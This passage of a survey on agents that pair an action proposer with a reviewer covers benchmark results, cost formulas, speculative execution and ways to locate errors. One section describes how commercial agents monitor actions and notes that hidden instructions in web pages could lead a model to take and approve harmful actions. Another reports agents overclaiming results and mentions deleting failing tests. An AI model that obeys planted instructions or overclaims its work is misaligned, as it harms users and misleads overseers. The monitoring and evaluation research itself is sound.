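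WebDreamer has to execute one of its candidates even if the simulation shows that all of them are bad. WAC, the corrector described earlier, is designed to get new proposals instead (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*). A language model first removes the clearly unreasonable actions. The world model then simulates one step ahead, and the judge answers a fixed set of questions about each prediction. The answers give a confidence of 0 for failing the task, 0.5 for partly completing it or 1 for fully completing it.

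When no action reaches the confidence threshold, WAC adds the proposer's new actions to the best of the old ones and runs the simulation again. After a fixed number of rounds, it executes the highest-scoring action so far, even if that action is still below the threshold.

WAC can use the same world model to help generate the candidates as well as to choose among them. Before any actions are sampled, a separate check determines whether the proposer needs advice. If it does, the world model suggests what to do next.

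Shen and colleagues compared WAC with their own re-runs of WebDreamer and of ReAct, which executes the first action it proposes. All the agents used the same Qwen model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | ReAct | WebDreamer | WAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 22.7% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

WAC's lead over WebDreamer is small, about four tasks on each benchmark. Shen and colleagues added WAC's parts one by one on a set of 56 tasks from a classified-ads site. Simulation, correction and advice each raised the success rate by 1.7 or 1.8 points, which is one task each. Simulation helped more clearly with a different model, GLM-4.5v. On the same 56 tasks, ReAct solved 21.4%, WebDreamer 33.9% and WAC 37.5%. Most of the gain from ReAct to WAC came from comparing predicted outcomes, and the rest of WAC added two tasks.

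In another test, WAC began each step with a single proposal instead of several. With the Qwen model, it solved 35.7% of the 56 tasks, the same as the full version. Criticism may be able to replace some of the sampling, though Shen and colleagues call this test preliminary. They also acknowledge that the simulations are approximate, so a wrong prediction can lead the judge to reject a good action.

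### Checking permission and safety

Some reviewers check only whether an action is allowed and leave the proposer to judge how useful it is. In reinforcement learning, a shield stops an agent from breaking fixed safety rules. With post-posed shielding, the agent ranks its actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that is safe.

Suppose a shield forbids deleting tests. The failing-test proposer ranks rerunning the test first, so the shield allows it, and the chance of success is 40%. If the proposer had ranked deletion first, the shield would have skipped to the second action on the list. Reading the log would work better, but the shield doesn't compare chances of success, so the proposer's ranking alone determines which safe action is chosen.

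Commercial agents usually check one proposed action at a time. Anthropic's Claude Duet, which entered a research preview in October 2026, works through a user's connected accounts while the user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), an automated check assesses whether each action matches what the user intended. The check runs outside the model that performs the task. That model reads web pages, which may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. Instructions that led the model to take a harmful action could also lead it to approve that action.

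Besides this check, Duet asks the user to approve actions such as payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages, and the request shows the action, its destination and its content. Some actions, such as trading securities, remain forbidden even if the user approves. Another classifier checks outgoing messages for private information. When it blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version.

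In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reviews every tool call. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that when the classifier blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

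The Gemini agent combines fixed rules with model judgement. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes Policy Guardian, which inspects commands, scripts and file edits before they run, using a fast rule-based check and a slower review by a language model. A separate Action Safety Agent evaluates proposed actions and requires the user to confirm those with a high impact before they run.

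A check of this kind can improve results a little even though it isn't designed to find the best action. Suppose it blocks deletion in the failing-test example and the proposer draws again until it gets something else. The chance of success rises from 41% to 46%, because deletion almost always fails and the agent had been choosing it 12% of the time. The chance that the agent reads the log rises only from 3.0% to 3.4%.

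### How good the reviewer has to be

An imperfect reviewer can still improve an agent. Bhandari and colleagues prove that a proposer and reviewer together do at least as well as the proposer alone if the actions the reviewer chooses have an average advantage of zero or more across the states the pair visits. An action's advantage is how far its value exceeds the average value of the proposer's actions.

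The proof is easiest to follow when the only reward is a 1 for success at the end and every run must finish. V(s) is the chance that the proposer, working alone from state s, would solve the task. We track V as the proposer and reviewer work through the task together.

1. At the start, V is the proposer's own success rate.
2. In each state, the pair takes an action a. On average, V then changes by exactly the advantage of that action, A(s, a), since this is how advantage is defined.
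3. When the run ends, the outcome is settled, and V becomes 1 for success or 0 for failure. The average of these final values is the pair's success rate.

The total change from start to finish is the sum of the changes at each step, so

success rate of the pair − success rate of the proposer = average over runs of Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ)

If the sum on the right is zero or more, the pair does at least as well. Bhandari and colleagues prove the more general version, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The sum then becomes an average over the states visited, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

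A reviewer can make some mistakes and still meet the condition. Suppose the reviewer in the failing-test example chooses only between editing the function, with an advantage of about 0.14, and deleting the test, with an advantage of about −0.36. Its average advantage would be zero if it chose the edit about 72% of the time. The reviewer doesn't have to estimate any values, because the result depends only on which actions it picks.

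The average covers the states that the proposer and reviewer reach together, which can differ from those the proposer reaches alone. A reviewer that judges well on recordings of the proposer's runs might steer the agent into unfamiliar situations and judge badly there, and the result does not rule this out.

Bhandari and colleagues also split the average advantage in each state into two parts:

average advantage = sampling gain − selection error

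The sampling gain is what a perfect reviewer would add by always choosing the best candidate. The selection error is how far the actual reviewer falls short of a perfect one. A reviewer that picks at random from independent samples has a selection error equal to the sampling gain, so it performs the same as the proposer alone.

The failing-test example shows how much the sampling gain depends on the candidate set. The proposer alone succeeds 41% of the time. Suppose a perfect reviewer makes this one choice and the proposer then continues alone. With a list of the top two actions, the reviewer picks the edit and reaches 55%. With four independent samples, the best available action is reading the log 11.5% of the time, the edit 61.7% of the time, and rerunning the test almost all the rest:

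0.115 × 0.80 + 0.617 × 0.55 + 0.269 × 0.40 ≈ 0.54

Eight samples would raise this to about 59%. With all four actions in the candidate set, the same reviewer would always read the log and reach 80%.

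## Does adding a reviewer make agents better, and what does it cost?

In most experiments from 2026, adding a reviewer raised an agent's success rate by one to eight percentage points. The largest gain, 18 points, came from a reviewer far stronger than the proposer, but a very strong reviewer might have done better by doing the task itself. Agents with a reviewer used about 1.1 to 8.7 times as much total computation as agents without one, depending mainly on how many steps the reviewer examined and how much it wrote.

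### Strong reviewers on terminal tasks

Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level best-of-N on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks for agents. The proposers were Qwen3.6-35B and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B, and the reviewers were two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each combination attempted every task four times, with an eight-hour limit per attempt.

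The success rates below are averages over the two reviewers. Where turns or tokens differed between the reviewers, the table gives both figures as a range.

| Proposer | Candidates per turn | Success | Turns per attempt | Output tokens, relative to no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1 (no review) | 47.5% | 65 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |
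| K2-Horizon | 1 (no review) | 73.3% | 70 | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |

Review helped both proposers, but K2-Horizon scored 1.2 points lower with eight candidates than with four. The difference is about nine attempts out of 712, so it may be chance. The time limit may also have contributed, because generating and comparing more candidates takes longer. The share of K2-Horizon's attempts that hit the limit rose from 0.4% with four candidates to 1.5% with eight.

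The gains over no review are better supported, though their exact size is uncertain. If every attempt were an independent trial, chance would typically move these differences by about three points. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the agents faced the same tasks with and without review. Qwen3.6's gain of 7.7 points is well above that, and K2-Horizon's gain of 4.6 points is above it by a smaller margin.

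The number of turns fell by 40 to 50%, but this overstates the saving because the reviewers favoured actions that chain several commands together. With eight candidates, K2-Horizon still wrote nearly five times as much text as it did alone, and Qwen3.6 about six times as much, not counting the reviewer's output. The multiples in the table count reviewer and proposer tokens equally, although a stronger model's tokens usually cost more, and they exclude the text that the models read. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach, mainly because of its cost.

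Review reduced different kinds of failure in the two proposers. K2-Horizon ran out of room for text in 4.2% of unassisted attempts but only 0.1% with eight candidates, while its rate of wrong submissions hardly changed. Qwen3.6 improved mainly because its wrong submissions fell from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6%.

The LLM judge that flagged looping in the unassisted runs also checked runs with review for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, including looping. With review, looping fell by 14 to 18 points. The share of runs in which Qwen3.6 overclaimed its results fell from 69% to 50% with eight candidates. The average number of bad behaviours in failed runs also fell, from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6.

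These behavioural results need some caution. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same model as one of the reviewers, so it may have favoured the kinds of action it would have chosen itself. Shorter runs also offer fewer opportunities to loop. The success rates don't depend on the judge, because they come from the benchmark's own checks.

### Small proposers that review themselves

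Kang and colleagues' study, from about the same time, mostly used smaller proposers. As given earlier, TMAX-9B succeeded in 50.0% of runs alone, 54.8% with pairwise self-review and 68.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer. With three runs on each of 98 tasks, self-review raised the number of successful runs from 147 to 161, and GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 200. The 14-run gain from self-review could be partly luck, but the 53-run gain from the stronger reviewer is too large to be explained that way.

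The researchers also trained a reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol compared pairs of candidate actions from 732 recorded runs, producing about 117,000 judgements with written reasons. They then trained a copy of the proposer to reproduce these judgements, so the agent doesn't use Sol when it runs. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which the system switches on for reviewing and off for proposing.

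The table shows success rates with eight candidates per step. FeatureBench tests whether agents can add features to existing software, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether they can fix real reported problems in open-source projects.

| Benchmark | Proposer | Alone | Untrained self-review | Trained reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench-Lite | TMAX-4B | 38.8% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| TerminalBench-Lite | TMAX-9B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 57.1% |
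| TerminalBench-Lite | TMAX-27B | 71.1% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | TMAX-9B | 21.7% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B) | 50.9% | 56.2% | not tested |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | TMAX-9B | 46.7% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| FeatureBench, 23 tasks | TMAX-9B | 1.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| FeatureBench, 23 tasks | TMAX-27B | 17.4% | 17.4% | 23.2% |

Some of these gains amount to only a few more successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, self-review added two successes in 150 runs. On FeatureBench, it raised TMAX-9B's successes from one to four in 69 runs. The stronger evidence is that self-review did not lower the success rate on any of these benchmarks and helped models ranging from 4 billion to 550 billion parameters.

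Over a whole run with eight candidates, the 9-billion-parameter reviewer produced about 126,000 tokens when it compared candidates in pairs, 7,000 when it scored them one at a time, and 600 when it picked from a list. When the reviewer answered without writing out its reasoning, the estimated cost of the whole agent fell by 21% and the agent's success rate did not drop.

Kang and colleagues also compared their trained reviewer with trajectory-level best-of-N. The reviewer matched the 57.1% success rate of choosing among five complete runs, using about a third of the tokens. Choosing among seven complete runs raised success to 59.2%. Success reached 66.3% when the two methods were combined, with the trained reviewer guiding every step of three runs and the proposer's own model then picking the best run.

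Choosing among complete runs can lower the score when a weak model does the choosing. TMAX-4B scored 38.8% on a single run but only 34.7% when it chose among three of its own runs. But reviewing its own work at each step raised its score slightly.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model score candidates on a 20-level scale. The reviewer averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of taking the most likely level. This separates candidates that would otherwise tie. In the paper's tests on complete runs, an ordinary judge gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons.

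They applied the method to individual steps on the benchmarks TauBench, which simulates customer service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Terminal-Bench, using Gemini 3 Flash.

| Candidates per step | TauBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| 9 | 55.7% | 54.3% |

Three candidates were enough for most of the gain on TauBench, while most of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from increasing the number from three to nine. The number of candidates that works well for one kind of task may therefore be too many or too few for another.

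### Reviewing only the doubtful steps

Most steps in a long task are routine, and comparing alternatives for each of them is expensive. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, built a reviewer that first decides whether a step needs a comparison at all. It is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and it works as follows:

1. The proposer generates one action.
2. The reviewer gives that action a score between 0 and 1.
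3. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.2, the agent executes the action at once.
4. If the score is lower, the proposer samples alternatives, making three candidates in all. The reviewer scores them, and the agent executes the best valid one.

The researchers call the first decision the gate. In the failing-test example, the agent would search for alternatives only if the gate gave rerunning the test a low score. Otherwise, the agent would rerun the test without looking for anything better.

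To train the reviewer, Zou and colleagues sampled contrasting actions at steps from 500 successful runs and executed each action to see its result. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions using those results, and the reviewer learned to predict such judgements before an action runs. In the best-performing version, the reviewer first lists criteria for the action and then scores the action against them.

#### The cost formula

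Zou and colleagues also derived a formula for what review costs. An ordinary run costs x for the text the proposer reads and y for the text it writes. With n candidates on a fraction c of the steps, the cost becomes approximately

(1 − z) × { x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy) } + gate cost

The first part in the braces is the cost of the proposer's reading. Extra candidates start from the same history, so a provider can store it and charge only a fraction α of the usual price to read it again. The second part is the cost of the proposer's writing, which is charged at full price for each extra candidate. The third part is the cost of the reviewer, which reads the history and writes output that costs β times as much as the proposer's output for one candidate. Better actions may shorten the run by a fraction z, which reduces all three costs.

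Suppose that reading makes up 80% of an ordinary run's cost and writing 20%, with n = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 2. These are the values Zou and colleagues use for their own illustration, apart from the number of candidates, which matches their experiments. If the reviewer examines every step, the cost before any shortening is

0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 3 + (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 1.12 + 0.60 + 1.20 = 2.92

A run with review would have to be 66% shorter to cost the same as one without. In the experiments, reviewing every step shortened runs by at most 17% for one proposer and 19% for the other. The reviewer accounts for 1.20 of the total and the extra candidates for 0.72, so using a cheaper reviewer saves more than generating fewer candidates. If the reviewer costs almost nothing, the run needs to be 42% shorter. If the reviewer also compares candidates at only 5% of the steps, the run needs to be about 3% shorter.

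#### Results on 500 tasks

The researchers tested their system on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two proposers. Figures after ± are the reported spread, and costs are multiples of each proposer's cost without review.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: success | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Self-review at every step | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
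| Untrained 4B reviewer at every step | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Trained 4B reviewer with gate | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Best of three complete runs | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, self-review at every step more than tripled the cost and barely changed the results. Kang and colleagues also found very little benefit from self-review on SWE-bench Verified, and most of their gains came on terminal tasks. However, they used eight candidates and pairwise comparison, while Zou and colleagues used three candidates, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the task.

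With the gate, the trained reviewer compared alternatives on 3.4% of MiniMax's steps, or about 1.6 steps per task. MiniMax gained 1.73 points, or eight to nine tasks out of 500, which is only slightly more than the baseline's spread of 1.40. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, this gain is about 1.8 times its standard error, which is suggestive but could easily be chance with so few runs. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's gain of 1.67 points is about 2.5 times its standard error.

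Zou and colleagues tried four versions of the gated reviewer, and all four beat the baseline with both proposers, which makes a real effect more likely. But for each proposer, the four versions share one baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance would make all four look good. The researchers also tuned the gate's threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the benchmark's tasks, which may inflate that result a little. They didn't tune it separately for DeepSeek.

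The evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in success. Comparing alternatives on only a few steps costs far less than comparing them on every step, and it didn't reduce success. The 4-billion-parameter model runs on local hardware, and Zou and colleagues count its cost as zero, so the reported 1.09 omits the cost of scoring the proposed action at every step, including steps where the model lets the action through.

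More review can make an agent worse. On the 202-task subset, the agent scored 68.5% without review. With one trained version of the reviewer, it scored 72.3% when the reviewer compared alternatives on about 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so on every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that training on clearly different actions didn't prepare the reviewer for the subtle differences among one proposer's samples. A reviewer that is good at spotting a poor action may therefore still be bad at ranking several plausible ones.

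How the reviewer fits into the agent's work also matters. Zou and colleagues told the proposer that a reviewer would choose among its suggestions, and asked it for varied alternatives. MiniMax's success rate fell from 75.5% to about 70%, a drop several times the spread of the baseline, although the runs were shorter. The agents departed most from their usual pattern when they would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. The researchers think the demand for alternatives disrupted this work.

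#### Replacing a doubtful action

A selective reviewer can also replace a poor action with a better one. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to label each proposed action as critical, exploratory or noisy. Critical actions advance the solution directly, exploratory ones reduce uncertainty, and noisy ones contribute little or lead the wrong way. The agent executes critical and exploratory actions unchanged, but the reviewing model replaces noisy actions and the reasoning behind them.

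Across six benchmarks of web search, terminal work and software engineering, this method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 6.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter agent, 5.2 for a 9-billion one and 3.2 for a 35-billion one. In one of the alternatives, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed three candidate actions at every step and chose one. The two smaller agents benefited partly from actions that a larger model wrote. That can't explain the 35-billion-parameter agent's gain, because its reviewer was the same size, but the reviewer did have extra training that drew on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's work.

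### When the stronger model could simply act

The reviewers in Bhandari and colleagues' study are better agents than the proposers they review. Kimi-K3 scores about 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in public tests with a different harness. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the paper reports 82% in one place and 90% in another. The pairs' highest average was 77.9%, for K2-Horizon with four candidates, so the reviewer would probably have solved more tasks alone. However, Bhandari and colleagues didn't run either reviewer alone in their own harness, and scores vary somewhat between harnesses.

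The pair could still be worthwhile if it were much cheaper. Suppose a strong model writes R tokens when it reviews a task, while a cheap proposer writes G tokens, and each of the strong model's tokens costs r times as much as one of the proposer's. Counting only written text, the pair is cheaper if the strong model, working alone, would write more than

R + G/r

tokens. With Qwen3.6 proposing four candidates per turn, Kimi-K3 wrote 89,000 tokens per attempt as the reviewer, and Qwen3.6 wrote 171,000. If Kimi-K3's tokens cost ten times as much, a price ratio invented for this example, the pair would save money only if Kimi-K3 alone wrote more than about 106,000 tokens per attempt. Even with a free proposer, the threshold would be 89,000.

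For comparison, Qwen3.6 wrote 50,000 tokens per attempt when it worked alone, and K2-Horizon wrote 72,000. The strong model therefore writes about as much when reviewing as a typical agent does when solving the whole task. It must also reread the history at every turn, which adds to the cost. These figures don't prove that the pair costs more, because Kimi-K3 ran at its highest reasoning setting and might write considerably more than either model. The same question applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point gain in Kang and colleagues' study, since Sol is itself a frontier model.

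Adding a reviewer makes more economic sense when the reviewer is cheap to run and too weak to replace the proposer. A 4-billion-parameter model couldn't realistically replace MiniMax-M2.7, but it may have improved MiniMax's results at little cost. Kwok and colleagues found something similar when the reviewer chose among complete runs on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and lighter model, raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing one of its five runs.

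Developers can also reduce the cost by training a small reviewer on a strong model's judgements. They pay for those judgements once and can then use the small reviewer on any number of tasks. In Kang and colleagues' study, though, training improved TMAX-9B's self-review by only 2.4 points on TerminalBench-Lite and not at all on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Bhandari and colleagues doubt that such reviewers will generalise well to new kinds of task.

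Selective review could also make it practical to use a strong model as the reviewer. If a small model checked each step and called on the strong model at only one in 30, the strong model would write far less than if it did the whole task. Zou and colleagues tried a version of this in which MiniMax chose among its own candidates whenever the small model flagged a step. This scored 73.3% on the 202-task subset, compared with 72.0% when the small model did both the flagging and the choosing. The difference is well within the spread of those results. Bhandari and colleagues also suggest reviewing only a few turns, but they haven't tested it.

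Trajectory-level best-of-N is hard to use on a user's own machine because the agent can't copy the machine for each attempt. This isn't a reason to prefer a proposer and reviewer over a stronger model acting alone, since both need only one machine.

### Using the fast model only for speed

A fast model can shorten the wait even when a stronger, slower model should make every decision. In speculative execution, the fast model predicts the slow model's next actions, and the slow model then generates its own. The system keeps a prediction only if the two match. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fast model with 0.6 billion parameters alongside slow models with 31 and 32 billion.

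Each round has three stages:

1. The fast model guesses up to k actions in a row. If the actions use tools, the system runs them in a copy of the environment, so that the fast model can see each result before it makes the next guess.
2. The slow model generates its own action for the present state and for the state after each guess. It works on all of these at the same time.
3. The system accepts the guesses in order until one differs from the slow model's action. It then takes the slow model's action at that point and discards the rest. If every guess matches, it also keeps the slow model's next action.

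Suppose the fast model in the failing-test example guesses that the agent will rerun the test and then edit the function. If the slow model also chooses to rerun the test, the system accepts that guess and already has the slow model's choice of next action. If the slow model chooses to read the log instead, the system discards both guesses and reads the log, even if the fast model assigned that action almost no probability. A bad guess wastes some computation, but it doesn't limit the slow model's options as a hard shortlist would.

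#### How much time it saves

When tools respond quickly, Xu and colleagues estimate the speedup as

speedup ≈ c / (β + D)

Here c is the average number of actions completed per round, D is the time spent guessing, and β is the time spent waiting for the slow model, which may be slightly longer than usual because the model handles several requests at once. Both times are measured in ordinary steps of the slow model. This β is unrelated to the one in Zou and colleagues' cost formula.

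For example, suppose the fast model makes two guesses, the first is right 70% of the time, and both are right 50% of the time. A round completes 1 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.2 actions on average, ignoring rounds in which the task ends. If guessing takes 0.15 times as long as an ordinary step and waiting takes 1.2 times as long, the agent runs 2.2 / 1.35 ≈ 1.6 times as fast.

Without special training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with Qwen3-32B's actions only 2% to 25% of the time, depending on the benchmark. After Xu and colleagues trained it on actions the slow model had taken on other tasks, agreement rose to between 64% and 75%. The table shows how much faster complete tasks ran with the trained model.

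| Benchmark | Kind of task | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | Planning | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| TaskBench | Planning | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| τ²-bench | Telecom support with tools | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| BFCL | Conversations with tool calls | 1.18 | 1.10 |

A τ²-bench task that took Qwen3-32B about three minutes would therefore take a little under two. The speedup was smaller on BFCL because the agent averaged only 2.6 steps per conversation turn, which left few chances to guess ahead.

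A more accurate guesser doesn't always speed up the agent more. Xu and colleagues also had Qwen3-32B guess its own actions with its reasoning switched off. On the two planning benchmarks, its guesses matched its actual actions about as often as the small model's did, or more often, but each guess took more than three times as long. The speedup was only 1.16 on one benchmark and 1.13 on the other.

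Slow tools also reduce the benefit, since the agent still has to wait for them. With five seconds added to every tool call, the speedup with Qwen3-32B fell to 1.20 on τ²-bench and to 1.02 on BFCL. Speculation also uses extra computation, because the system throws away some of the slow model's responses. In one τ²-bench test, the slow model wrote 16% more tokens than it did without speculation.

The slow model generates every action that takes effect, but complete runs can still turn out differently. When a server processes several requests together, its rounding errors change slightly, which can change a word in the model's reasoning and eventually an action. In 16 comparisons on the two tool benchmarks, success rose in eight, fell in five and stayed the same in three. No comparison differed by more than three tasks.

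Speculation therefore cannot raise the success rate above the slow model's own, whereas review can raise a proposer's success rate above what it achieves alone. Speculation also still requires a copy of the environment in which to run the fast model's tool calls, and an agent that works directly on someone's computer may not have one.

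## How can one tell whether the proposer or the reviewer is at fault?

When an agent takes a poor action, either the proposer left the better actions out of the candidate set or the reviewer failed to choose one that was in it. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that separates these two errors. The paper studies the recommendation systems of platforms such as YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest, where several fast proposers each pick items from a huge catalogue and a slower, more accurate reviewer decides what the user sees.

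Let v be the value of an action, a\* the best action available, ã the best action in the candidate set, and a the action the reviewer chooses. The total loss is then

v(a\*) − v(a) = [v(a\*) − v(ã)] + [v(ã) − v(a)]

The first bracket is the proposer's loss and the second is the reviewer's loss. In the failing-test example, the best action is reading the log, with a value of 0.80. When the list contains only the top two actions, the best candidate is editing the function, with a value of 0.55.

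| Reviewer's choice | Proposer's loss | Reviewer's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the function | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rerun the test | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

A better reviewer could recover at most 0.15. Adding the log to the list would remove the proposer's loss, but it would reduce the total loss only if the reviewer chose the log. If the reviewer still reran the test, its loss would rise to 0.40 and the total would stay the same.

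Bhandari and colleagues' formula, given earlier, also includes the reviewer's loss, which they call selection error. But it starts from the average value of the proposer's actions, so it has no term for good actions missing from the candidate set.

Many benchmarks only mark each step right or wrong. In that case,

share of correct steps = candidate recall × selection accuracy

*Correct but Unselectable* (2026) points out that errors split exactly into a proposer's loss and a reviewer's loss whenever the reviewer has to choose from the proposed candidates. The proposer's loss is the share of steps with no correct candidate, and the reviewer's loss is the share of steps where there was a correct candidate but the reviewer chose an incorrect one.

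One can split the earlier figures for MindAct this way. MindAct is the web agent in which a small model shortlists page elements for a larger one. Losses are in percentage points.

| Elements on the list | Proposer's loss | Reviewer's loss | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 5 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 64% |
| 10 | 26.5 | 32.1 | 56% |
| 50 | 11.1 | 46.9 | 47% |

As the list grows, most of the loss moves from the proposer to the reviewer. Selection accuracy falls by half, but the larger model did not necessarily become worse at judging elements, since it had more wrong ones to choose from. The steps whose correct element appears only in a long list may also be harder. Comparing two reviewers fairly therefore requires giving them the same candidate sets.

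### Tests that locate the fault

The table below gives invented results for two agents on the same recorded steps. Each agent's proposer ranks five actions, and each agent chooses correctly on 45% of steps.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as built | 45% | 45% | Overall accuracy, but not the source of the errors |
| Candidate recall | 50% | 90% | The best score possible with these candidates |
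| Selection accuracy | 90% | 50% | How well the reviewer chooses when it has a correct candidate |
| Random choice from the same candidates | 20% | 20% | The score of a reviewer that knows nothing |
| Proposer alone, taking its first choice | 35% | 47% | Whether review helps at all |
| Stronger reviewer, same candidates | 48% | 70% | How much better selection would add |
| Better proposer, same reviewer | 72% | 46% | How much better candidates would add |

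Agent A needs a better proposer, since its reviewer already gets 45 of a possible 50 points. Agent B needs a better reviewer. Its reviewer would look useful if compared only with random choice, which it beats by 25 points, but it does slightly worse than taking the proposer's first choice. If the proposer gives independent samples instead of a ranked list, the two comparisons are equivalent.

On a single step, candidate recall equals the score a hypothetical perfect reviewer would get (oracle selection). In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) gave every method they tested the same initial candidates, so that none could gain from starting with better ones by chance.

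*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) combines three of these results into a measure called oracle-gap recovery:

recovery = (agent − proposer alone) / (oracle selection − proposer alone)

Agent A recovers 10 of a possible 15 points, or 67%. Agent B recovers −2 of 43, or about −5%. A large gap with low recovery indicates a weak reviewer, while high recovery means further gains have to come mainly from the proposer.

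In real systems, either the proposer or the reviewer can be at fault. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tests a system that generates five candidate solutions for each grid puzzle. A random candidate would be correct 46.4% of the time, while submitting two candidates that scored high on the puzzle's worked examples solved 57.5% of puzzles. Part of that gain comes from having two guesses. The clearer evidence is that, for most puzzles, either most candidates were correct or none were, so the reviewer's choice could make little difference. The paper concludes that the system needs more varied candidates.

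*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) describes the opposite case, in a system that writes criteria for grading due-diligence work. The system's candidate pools covered about 88% of the criteria in reference lists. When it chose 30 criteria without seeing the reference, it recovered only 20% to 29% of the reference criteria. A selection procedure that could see the reference chose 30 from the same pools and recovered 78% to 86%.

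#### When there is no answer key

Researchers can't calculate recall directly on terminal tasks, but they can estimate a candidate's value by repeatedly copying the environment, executing the candidate and letting the proposer finish the task. This takes a lot of compute. In the failing-test example, the values of editing the function and rerunning the test differ by 0.15, and each action would need almost 90 completions for that difference to be twice its standard error.

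These estimates would give the reviewer's loss. The proposer's loss is harder to measure because it depends on the best available action, which may be one that nobody has thought of. Researchers can draw many more samples, or ask a stronger model or a person for suggestions. If one of these actions is better than the best original candidate, the difference between the two is a lower bound on the proposer's loss.

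Replacing only the proposer or only the reviewer is easier, but in a complete run, a new reviewer chooses different actions, which lead to different situations and therefore to different candidates later. Only a test on recorded steps keeps the candidates the same.

### How small misses compound

MindAct's list of 50 elements includes the correct one on 88.9% of steps for new tasks on familiar websites. Mind2Web tasks have 7.3 actions on average, and a task counts as solved only if every step is correct. If misses are independent, the chance that the correct element stays available throughout a task of average length is

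0.889^7.3 ≈ 0.42

Even a perfect reviewer would then solve at most about 42% of such tasks. The same calculation gives about 31% for unfamiliar websites and 32% for new domains. To include the correct element at every step in 90% of tasks, the proposer would need about 98.6% recall per step.

The true ceiling is probably higher than 42%, because errors tend to cluster. Deng and colleagues report that the largest trained version of MindAct got 52.0% of steps right. If its errors were independent, it would solve about 0.8% of tasks of average length, but it solved 5.2%. Some tasks are shorter or easier than others, so the model is more likely to finish them without an error. The shortlist's misses probably cluster in the same way.

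Even a search with high recall can miss the right tool at some point in a long task. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba Cloud that searches thousands of tools and shows an agent a small selection. A selection of 15 tools includes the right one 98% of the time. One of the paper's cloud-network tasks takes about ten rounds of tool selection. If misses were independent, the right tool would be available in all ten rounds 82% of the time. A miss need not be final, because the agent can search again.

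Showing the model every tool isn't a simple solution either. In the same study, the share of cases in which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as it was shown more tools.

### Removing MindAct's filter

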